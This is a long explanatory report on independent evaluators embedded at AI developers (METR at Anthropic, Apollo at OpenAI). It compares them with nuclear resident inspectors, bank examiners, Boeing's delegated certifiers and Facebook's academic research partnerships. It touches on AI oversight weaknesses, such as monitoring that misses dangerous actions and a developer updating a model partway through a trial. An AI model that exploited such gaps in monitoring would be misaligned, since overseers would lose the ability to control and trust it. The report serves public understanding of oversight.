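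Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR's main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three models the public had never seen, whose training ended between July and October.

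METR concluded from this and other evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. This is wider than the statistical interval, presumably because it also allows for doubts about the index. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate real progress. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

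METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff mostly used models as assistants and did not hand whole projects over to them. In informal polls, employees estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the newest model as they would have been without AI. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because employees gave them little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

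The 80% figure helps compare METR's finding with Anthropic's own statements. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, Anthropic would have worked at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra AI help, so the help made research about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). The same calculation gives a speedup of 1.2 times at the bottom of METR's range and 2.1 times at the top. The true effect of AI is probably somewhat larger, because Anthropic's staff already had some help from models in the earlier period.

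In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). METR read both the public report and a private version, and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The two claims about doubling do not directly contradict each other, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while Anthropic compared itself with a company that had no AI.

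By September the gap was smaller. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the safety report for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The Haiku 5.5 report put it at 1.7. METR explained that its own figure was higher because it had data on newer, unreleased models. METR's result therefore agrees with what Anthropic said in September, and adds independent confirmation, more recent data and an estimate of how much of the change came from AI.

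Readers can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR's summary of the redactions, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, mentions a table of the key evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

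NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team about that judgement, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit the evidence together. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the project. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks, so readers can see the benchmark trend but cannot check most of the explanation.

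Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying.

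Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion that was in tension with Amodei's call to slow down, but the company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like the idea of a developer that is improving twice as fast. More reassuringly, Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it probably did not just find what it was looking for.

The report also raised questions about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish promised an analysis of where the company stands against the policy.

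### Can these arrangements work?

After Anthropic announced METR's access, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the scheme to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but Krell said banks get whole teams of them. He expects that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and that anything they don't get to will go unreviewed.

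The pilots support both sides of this argument. One person found real flaws in three weeks, so a small team is worth having. But a flaw found in one area is weak evidence about the safety of the rest, and a clean report from six people would also be weak evidence unless it covered a narrow question. Apollo's four claims suit a small team better than a general verdict on OpenAI would. Krell's own test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

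Developers can also end the access, since they granted it voluntarily. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that this gives developers leverage over what evaluators report, even if no one mentions it. METR and Redwood's remarks about the Hugging Face report suggest she is right. Agreeing on terms in advance, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, would make it harder for a developer to cut access during a dispute. But the developer could still let the agreement lapse, and Apollo's lasts only four months. Public pledges help a little, because a company that drops a well-known evaluator now has to explain why.

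Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' complaints that OpenAI has already fallen short of its pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

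OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and they have a way to get the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold data for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step.

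Judging by the published terms, the critics have the better case. An employee working on safety does not normally need permission to talk to a colleague on another team. But the assessors get training data, source code and unreleased checkpoints, which is far more than most outside testers have had. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by letting them speak privately to any willing employee.

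The developers' main worry is that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, which is plausible because METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. One of Reuters' sources said the measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues also suggest cooling-off periods after an assessment.

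Each of these measures has a drawback. Employees are less likely to speak frankly about a problem when a colleague is watching, which is why METR has asked for private interviews. A ban on working at two developers at once would force evaluators to staff each one separately, and Krell already thinks six people are too few.

Even with these measures, some information will have to stay secret, but the public doesn't have to rely on one evaluator's word about it. A second evaluator, or a government institute such as UK AISI, could read METR's unredacted report and announce whether it agrees with the conclusions, without publishing the road map that McCandlish wants to protect.

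## Inspectors inside banks, nuclear plants and Boeing

Anthropic compared METR's evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Charnock and colleagues cite nuclear power as another precedent. In both industries, government employees have worked on company premises for decades. In aircraft certification, by contrast, Boeing's own employees do part of the government's checking.

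| | Nuclear resident inspectors | Bank examiners | Boeing's authorised representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs them | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A bank regulator, such as a regional Federal Reserve Bank | Boeing |
| Who can dismiss them | The Commission | The regulator | Boeing |
| What they may see | The plant, its records and its daily work | The bank's records and staff | Boeing's internal designs and tests |
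| What they can stop | Nothing alone, but the Commission can order a shutdown | Nothing alone, but the regulator can lower ratings and issue orders | They can refuse to approve items delegated to them; the aviation regulator can refuse to certify an aircraft or can ground it |

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American civilian reactors and keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant. It has about 150 resident inspectors, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. The inspectors visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees about safety concerns. They also check whether the company has fixed the problems it already knows about. An inspector who finds something serious tells the company and NRC managers, and the managers decide whether to take enforcement action.

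Federal regulations require nuclear plant operators to give resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to the usual security and radiation rules. Operators are therefore legally required to provide the kind of "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised AI evaluators. They must also supply office space, and their staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Operators pay fees that cover most of the NRC's budget, but they can't choose their inspectors or withhold the money after a bad report.

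Inspectors usually live near the plant, which creates a risk of capture. Someone who spends years among the people they inspect may come to see problems as those people do, even without a bribe or threat. The NRC therefore discourages inspectors from social activities that involve plant employees, makes them disclose existing relationships, and moves them after seven years at most. However, each departing inspector takes away years of knowledge about the plant.

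The programme began as a trial in 1974. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the NRC decided in 1977 to make it permanent and assigned 20 inspectors in 1978. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident sped up an expansion already under way, and by 1981 every operating plant site had a resident inspector.

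It is hard to tell how much the inspectors have improved safety. No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979, but the industry also changed its training and control rooms after that year's accident. *Resident Inspector Program*, published by the NRC, which employs the inspectors, says they contribute directly to plant safety. Praise from the Union of Concerned Scientists carries more weight because the group often criticizes the NRC, but it is still an opinion.

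In 2002 the system came close to a disaster at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. The year before, the NRC had learned that nozzles in the lids of similar reactors were cracking. It asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by 31 December. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its planned spring refuelling shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but their managers agreed to a compromise date in mid-February.

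When workers finally examined the lid, they found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the reactor's high-pressure cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the delay was largely meant to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown.

The inspectors stationed at the plant had missed the danger too. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had considered FirstEnergy a good performer and so asked fewer questions.

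### Examiners and the New York Fed

Large American banks have long had government examiners working on their premises. The banking law that Charnock and colleagues cite lets examiners of national banks go through all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. If they find a weakness, they can issue a formal finding that the bank must address. Their agency can also lower the bank's rating or take enforcement action. Examiners' findings are confidential, unlike the NRC's inspection reports, which are mostly public.

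After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of Wall Street's biggest banks, asked David Beim of Columbia University to study its failings. He had unrestricted access and delivered his report in 2009. *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a ProPublica investigation reprinted by Common Dreams, says Beim found that examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors and that layers of review weakened their findings. He also found that gatekeepers used their authority to protect the banks they supervised.

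One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior Fed officers asked him to remove the quotation but gave no argument for it, and he refused, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), another reprint. Beim relied on what staff told him, so his evidence can't show how many findings the Fed softened or how that affected the banks.

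The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said that her superiors pressed her to change this conclusion and that she refused. The Fed fired her in May 2012, after about seven months. It denied that her findings were the reason, and a federal judge later threw out her lawsuit.

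Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings in 2014. They show how cautiously some Fed officials handled Goldman, but they don't establish why she lost her job. At a U.S. Senate hearing after the broadcasts (*Senate Hearing 113-570*), a senator said former employees' accounts suggested a return to "business as usual" at the New York Fed.

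Goldman could not dismiss Segarra because she worked for a public body, but managers at that body who disagreed with her could.

### Two years of warnings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology and life-science companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. Seven weeks after the bank failed, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review criticizing its own supervision.

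The review, condensed in the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, shows that examiners found many of the bank's problems in time. In March 2021 the San Francisco Fed assigned a new team of 20 people to the bank, up from about eight. Its warnings, and the Fed's response, went as follows:

- In November 2021, examiners issued six findings about liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money back. They left the rating alone, partly because the bank had received a satisfactory one in July and staff wondered whether they could reasonably change it so soon.
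- That month the Fed's head office also waived the annual rating, so that the team could gather more support for downgrading the bank's governance, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.
- In May 2022, the team issued three urgent findings about the board, risk management and internal audit.
- In August 2022, the Fed downgraded the bank for the first time since 2017.
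- In November 2022, examiners issued a formal finding about interest-rate risk. They had noticed weaknesses there in 2020 and 2021, but had raised them only as advice.

On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank. Managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day, which would have brought the total to about 85% of deposits. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March. The Federal Reserve had issued 54 findings about the bank since 2019, and 31 were still open, about three times as many as at similar banks. It had also spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement, which it had not yet delivered.

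The review blames a culture of seeking consensus and gathering ever more evidence. The San Francisco Fed had the authority to change ratings, but it usually sought agreement from staff in Washington, and it needed their approval to take enforcement action against a bank of this size. The Fed had also moved towards less assertive supervision after Congress relaxed the rules for all but the very largest banks.

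Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) disputes that the examiners were timid. It argues that they were "plenty assertive", but about governance and procedure rather than the financial risks that destroyed the bank. The Fed's timeline partly supports this, because examiners did not issue a formal finding on interest-rate risk until four months before the collapse. But they had issued six findings on liquidity a year earlier, and a bank run is a liquidity crisis. They were slow, however, to make the bank act on those findings.

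### How Boeing's employees certify aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. The agency doesn't have enough engineers to check every part, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives check designs against FAA rules on the agency's behalf. They know the aircraft far better than an outsider could, but Boeing pays them and controls their careers.

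The 737 MAX's new, larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could push the nose towards the ground.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, reconstructs how this software escaped adequate review:

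1. In December 2011, Boeing agreed to cut the price of each MAX sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737. With 200 firm orders and 191 options, that put $200 million to nearly $400 million at stake.
2. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
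3. In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Their minutes warned that calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan.
4. In December 2015, an authorised representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. Boeing kept the single-sensor design.
5. On 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the aircraft's tail further at low speed. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.
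6. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.
7. In June 2016, after a test flight, an authorised representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and about MCAS activating repeatedly. Colleagues dismissed them, and the representative did not take them to the FAA.
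8. In March 2017, the FAA certified the aircraft.

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who was riding in the cockpit, realised what was happening and told the crew how to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. He was not aboard the same aircraft the next day, when MCAS pushed its nose down more than 20 times before it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had.

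### What Congress found and changed

The committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA it considered captured. It documented four cases on the MAX programme in which authorised representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests. Not all of them broke a rule, since Boeing, for example, was not required to share the ten-second test. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with regulations, which the committee took as evidence that the regulations were inadequate.

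In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for instance over lightning protection on the 787. In a later survey of FAA safety staff, 49% of respondents expected safety concerns to go unaddressed. So the agency might not have acted even if Boeing's employees had passed on every warning.

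The House report's partisan authorship calls for some caution, but an audit from within the executive branch reached similar conclusions. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general's office also judged that Boeing's structure did not give its authorised representatives enough independence. The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations.

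Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the terms:

- The FAA must approve the individuals whom a manufacturer selects to act for it, and assign its own safety advisers to them.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.
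- Before it delegates decisions about a new critical feature, the FAA must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.
- Managers who interfere with employees acting for the FAA face civil penalties, and employees who report safety problems get legal protection.

These rules directly address several steps in the MCAS story. A company could no longer lawfully withhold information about such a system just because nobody had asked for it. But the representatives are still company employees. An expert panel set up under the act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still affect representatives' pay and their chances of being laid off.

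### Which conditions made a difference

The nuclear programme appears to have the best record of the three, though serious accidents are too rare for a firm ranking. Its inspectors do not depend on the company for their careers, they can inspect the plant without asking permission, and the public can read most of what they report. Boeing's representatives had comparable knowledge but depended on a company that had hundreds of millions of dollars at stake in getting a light review.

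Making inspectors public employees is not enough, as the New York Fed's examiners found. A bigger team is not enough either. Silicon Valley Bank failed two years after the Fed had more than doubled the number of people supervising it. At both Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank, someone close to the problem had seen it well before the disaster. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, staff who wanted an earlier shutdown had already drafted the order. These cases lacked a quick route from the person who saw the problem to someone able and willing to stop the work.

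A limit fixed in advance can shorten that route, because nobody then has to argue over whether the evidence is strong enough. Nuclear licences contain such limits. If a plant exceeds one, its operator has to correct the problem or shut down within a set time. But officials still have to apply the limits. In 2022 Silicon Valley Bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests. This broke a federal regulation and should have led to a demand for immediate action, but the bank and its supervisors both treated the shortfall as "operational".

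### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI evaluators have few settled limits to apply. An NRC inspector can compare a measured leak with the maximum in the plant's licence, but an AI evaluator who finds that a developer's monitoring misses one in 20 dangerous actions has no agreed standard for deciding whether the developer should stop. Until standards exist, evaluators have to argue each case on its merits, which is how the Fed lost so much time.

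AI evaluators also have less time to resolve disputes than inspectors of reactors or aircraft do. A reactor can run for decades with few design changes, and Boeing took more than five years to get the MAX from its first large orders to certification. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 about three months after Mythos 5. At that pace, an enforcement agreement that took seven months to write could concern a model two versions old. A seven-year limit on inspectors' postings would also do little to prevent regulatory capture, because whole generations of models would come and go during a single posting.

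The largest difference is legal authority. The NRC can close a plant, and the FAA can ground an aircraft even if its manufacturer insists it is safe. METR has no such power over Anthropic, but unlike bank examiners it can publish criticism. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors could not know about the 31 open findings. Regulators have a reason to keep such findings secret, since publishing them might have started the run. A report that an AI developer's monitoring is weak could help an attacker, but it would not make the developer collapse overnight.

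Developers could adopt some of the nuclear rules by contract, namely unannounced access, limits on social ties between evaluators and staff, and a ban on warning staff that an evaluator is coming. They could also promise to halt a model's release when evaluators object. But a developer that disagreed with its evaluators could end the contract, whereas a nuclear operator that disagrees with the NRC has to obey or go to court.

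## Facebook's research partnerships with academics

University scientists wanted to know how Facebook affects elections, but they had none of the NRC's legal powers, and only the company could see what its 231 million monthly adult users in the United States were reading. From 2018, Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, made agreements that let some of them study the platform.

### How Social Science One divided the work

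Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One in 2018, soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic had sold Facebook users' data to a private company. King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, describe a standoff. A company's staff and consultants can see its data but need permission to publish, while outside academics can publish freely but can't see the data. Their solution gave access to one group of academics and the freedom to publish to another:

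1. A commission of senior academics signs confidentiality agreements and gets full access to the company's data, staff and plans. Members with this access give up the right to publish from it without the company's approval.
2. The commission works out which questions the data could answer and invites proposals.
3. Independent academics apply, other academics review the proposals, and the commission chooses.
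4. The winners get data from Facebook and money from a pool funded by eight foundations with differing political views. They can publish without Facebook's approval.
5. If Facebook withholds something the commission needs, the commission tells the public.

Neither Facebook nor the foundations could choose projects, but Facebook approved the general topic, helped appoint the two chairs, and could stop a project that threatened users' privacy, a court case or the company's trade secrets. In *Alternatives to Social Science One*, Levi and Rajala (2020) found the design reasonable for highly sensitive personal data but doubted that it suited every kind of data.

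By August 2019, 16 months after the launch, Facebook still had not supplied the data it had promised. Five of the eight foundations gave it a deadline and threatened to pull out. But their money went to the researchers, so if they had left, Facebook would have lost some goodwill and the academics their grants.

Facebook released the main dataset in February 2020. It covered about 38 million links, and Facebook had processed about a billion gigabytes of data to make it, according to the Charles Koch Foundation, one of the funders. For each link it gave the number of views, clicks, shares and reactions, broken down by users' country, age, gender and political leaning.

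### Noise, missing links and missing users

To protect users, Facebook and Social Science One used differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to published counts. In its simplest form, the method guarantees that for any possible result R,

Pr(R with your data) ≤ e^ε × Pr(R without your data),

and that the same holds with the two sides swapped. If ε is 0.1, adding one person's data makes any result at most about 11% more likely, so the published numbers reveal very little about what that person clicked on. A smaller ε gives better privacy but needs more noise.

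If the noise has a standard deviation of 50 clicks, it hardly matters for a link with 100,000 clicks, but a link with 30 could easily appear to have 80, or minus 20. The errors partly cancel when researchers add up many links. Across 10,000 links with 30 clicks each, the noise in the total is about 50 × √10,000, or 5,000 clicks, which is less than 2% of the true 300,000. So researchers can still study broad patterns, but they can learn little about rare links or small groups of users. Noise in individual counts also makes correlations look weaker than they are unless researchers correct for it.

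The dataset also left out links that users had publicly shared fewer than 100 times. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen and colleagues compared the dataset with browsing data from Nielsen, a market research company. Fake news accounted for 2.5% of clicks in the Nielsen data as a whole, but 7% when they kept only links that were also in Facebook's dataset. Anyone who treated the dataset as representative of everything on Facebook would have thought fake news was nearly three times as common as it was.

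In September 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had given researchers mistakenly left out American users with no detectable political leanings, about half of its US users. Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher in Italy, had found the error, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021). Engadget reported that the error came to light because of a transparency report Facebook had published in August. King said that dozens of papers had relied on the data, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

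When Allen and colleagues repeated their analysis with corrected data, fake news's share of clicks fell from 10% to 7%. The error had made Facebook look worse, which is some evidence that it was accidental. But King and Persily had designed the commission to vouch for the data, and the flaw went unnoticed for about a year and a half. Nominally full access did not ensure that anyone checked the totals against another source.

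### The 2020 election study

King and Persily recommended Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University (NYU), who led Facebook's next partnership. Stroud and Tucker recruited 15 more academics, drawing on Social Science One's members, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. The academics worked with Meta's researchers to run experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election.

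Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. They registered their analysis plans before they had any data, and the plans became public when the papers came out. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The lead academic authors had the final say on analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project and reported on it independently.

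The first four papers came out in July 2023, about two years later than planned. Three reported experiments on users who had agreed to take part, each lasting three months:

- Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the usual algorithm with a feed that showed the newest posts first. Time on Facebook fell by about a fifth. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8%, from a low base of 2.6% of the feed, while uncivil content fell by 43%.
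- *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes the effect of removing reshared posts. Political news fell by more than half and untrustworthy content by 30.6%, but participants also knew less about the news.
- Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, showed some of their 23,377 participants fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. These sources supplied 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% in the comparison group.

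None of the three changes had a detectable effect on political polarisation. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of eight measures of attitudes. An effect of that size would move an average person only to about the 55th percentile, so the study gave much stronger evidence that any effect was small than a null result from a small sample would have.

The fourth paper was an observational study of which political news links users across the United States saw. It found that conservatives and liberals often saw different ones. Of the links that fact-checkers had rated false, 97% had more conservative than liberal viewers, though such links were rare.

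Three months around a presidential election may be too short, or too late in a campaign, to change people's politics. The experiments also changed only the participants' own feeds. Iyer (2023) notes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that their friends still had the usual algorithm, which could influence what those friends shared. The results therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if Facebook changed everyone's feed for years.

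In another experiment during the same election campaign, 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users agreed to deactivate their accounts before the election. Some did so for six weeks, and the comparison group for only the first of those weeks. Those who stayed off longer participated less in politics, mainly online. They also reported feeling slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *US 2020 Election Study*. The experiment's first results appeared only in 2024, and by May 2025 the project had published six of a planned 16 or 17 papers.

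### "Independence by permission"

Wagner attended about 350 online meetings and interviewed 41 people. He judged the research rigorous, transparent and ethical, but he did not consider the project a model for others, because the academics had only "independence by permission".

He explained why to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics could not hold raw data on individual users, but they could check the code and watch on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran an analysis. Meta would not let them invent new features that might reduce polarisation, so they could test only changes such as a chronological feed.

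The academics also had to know what to ask for. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. One academic team asked for network data, which shows who is connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

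Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers expected the experiments to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing them first. That favoured the company, because the first headlines reported that Facebook did not seem to polarise people. But the experiments were quicker to analyse, and the academics agreed to the order.

Meta could influence how the public understood the papers without altering them. Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that there was little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner replied that no serious researcher had claimed they were the only cause. Wagner and *Science* thought Clegg had gone beyond the evidence. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out,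 but waited after Stroud and Tucker objected.

### Facebook's algorithm changed during the experiment

In September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues made a more serious criticism in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed during the experiments, to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. Guess and colleagues had compared the chronological feed with this temporarily altered algorithm, and their paper did not report the changes.

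Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported that content from such sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one (equivalently, its share was 68.8% larger in the chronological feed). The emergency changes may explain a considerable part of that gap.

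The period of reduced misinformation covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. By a rough calculation, if the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and did not affect the chronological feed, the normal algorithm would have shown people about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did. If the changes had been in force for all 91 days, the figure would have been about 22%. These estimates are uncertain because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and a surge in false claims after the election may have hidden part of the changes' effect. Still, the algorithm probably did show people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, though the difference was smaller than the paper reported. The finding on attitudes is harder to adjust, because nobody knows how the participants would have reacted to the normal algorithm.

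Guess and colleagues replied in *Science*. They had already acknowledged in their original paper that a comparison with a different ranking system might have given different results. In Meta's defence, it had publicly announced algorithm changes at the time. According to Courthouse News, Wagner told the editor of *Science* that the researchers had not discussed the changes widely. *Science* nevertheless ran an editorial raising doubts about the paper's conclusions.

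Bagchi and colleagues proposed that platforms disclose major changes to their algorithms, because a company could temporarily improve its behaviour if it knows scientists are studying it. The exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public. AI evaluators face the same problem in any trial that lasts several weeks, because a developer can update a model or its filters partway through.

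The critics found the drop without Meta's involvement, using the links dataset that Facebook had created for Social Science One. Although the first partnership was flawed, it had given outsiders a way to check the second. But when the critics published their analysis, Facebook had not updated the dataset since 2022.

A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, also complicates the 2020 results. Researchers working without the company found that moving people from a chronological feed to X's algorithm shifted their political opinions to the right, while moving people the other way had little effect, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. One explanation is that the algorithm changes which accounts people follow, and they keep following those accounts after it is switched off. If so, an experiment that only turns an algorithm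 off, as Guess and colleagues' did, would miss much of its influence. X differs from Facebook, so this does not prove that the same happened there.

### A legal right to data in the European Union

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives independent researchers a legal right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. In *Finally, Access*, Ohme and Seiling (2026) call it the first such right. Before Article 40, researchers depended on whatever the platforms offered voluntarily.

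The law gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms. They can ask a platform directly for data that are already publicly accessible. To get non-public data, such as records of what users saw or which posts the platform removed, they must become "vetted researchers". They apply with a specific project on systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, and must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data safe.

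An independent national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, assesses the application and passes approved requests to the platform. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it does not have the data or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides whether to agree. In the 2020 study, by contrast, Meta decided which data it could safely share.

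This would have helped the team that wanted network data, if it had known that the data existed. The EU's detailed rules therefore also specify what platforms and regulators must publish to help researchers apply, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services*. But a right to data doesn't include a right to run experiments, so scientists who want to change what thousands of people see in their feeds still need the platform's cooperation.

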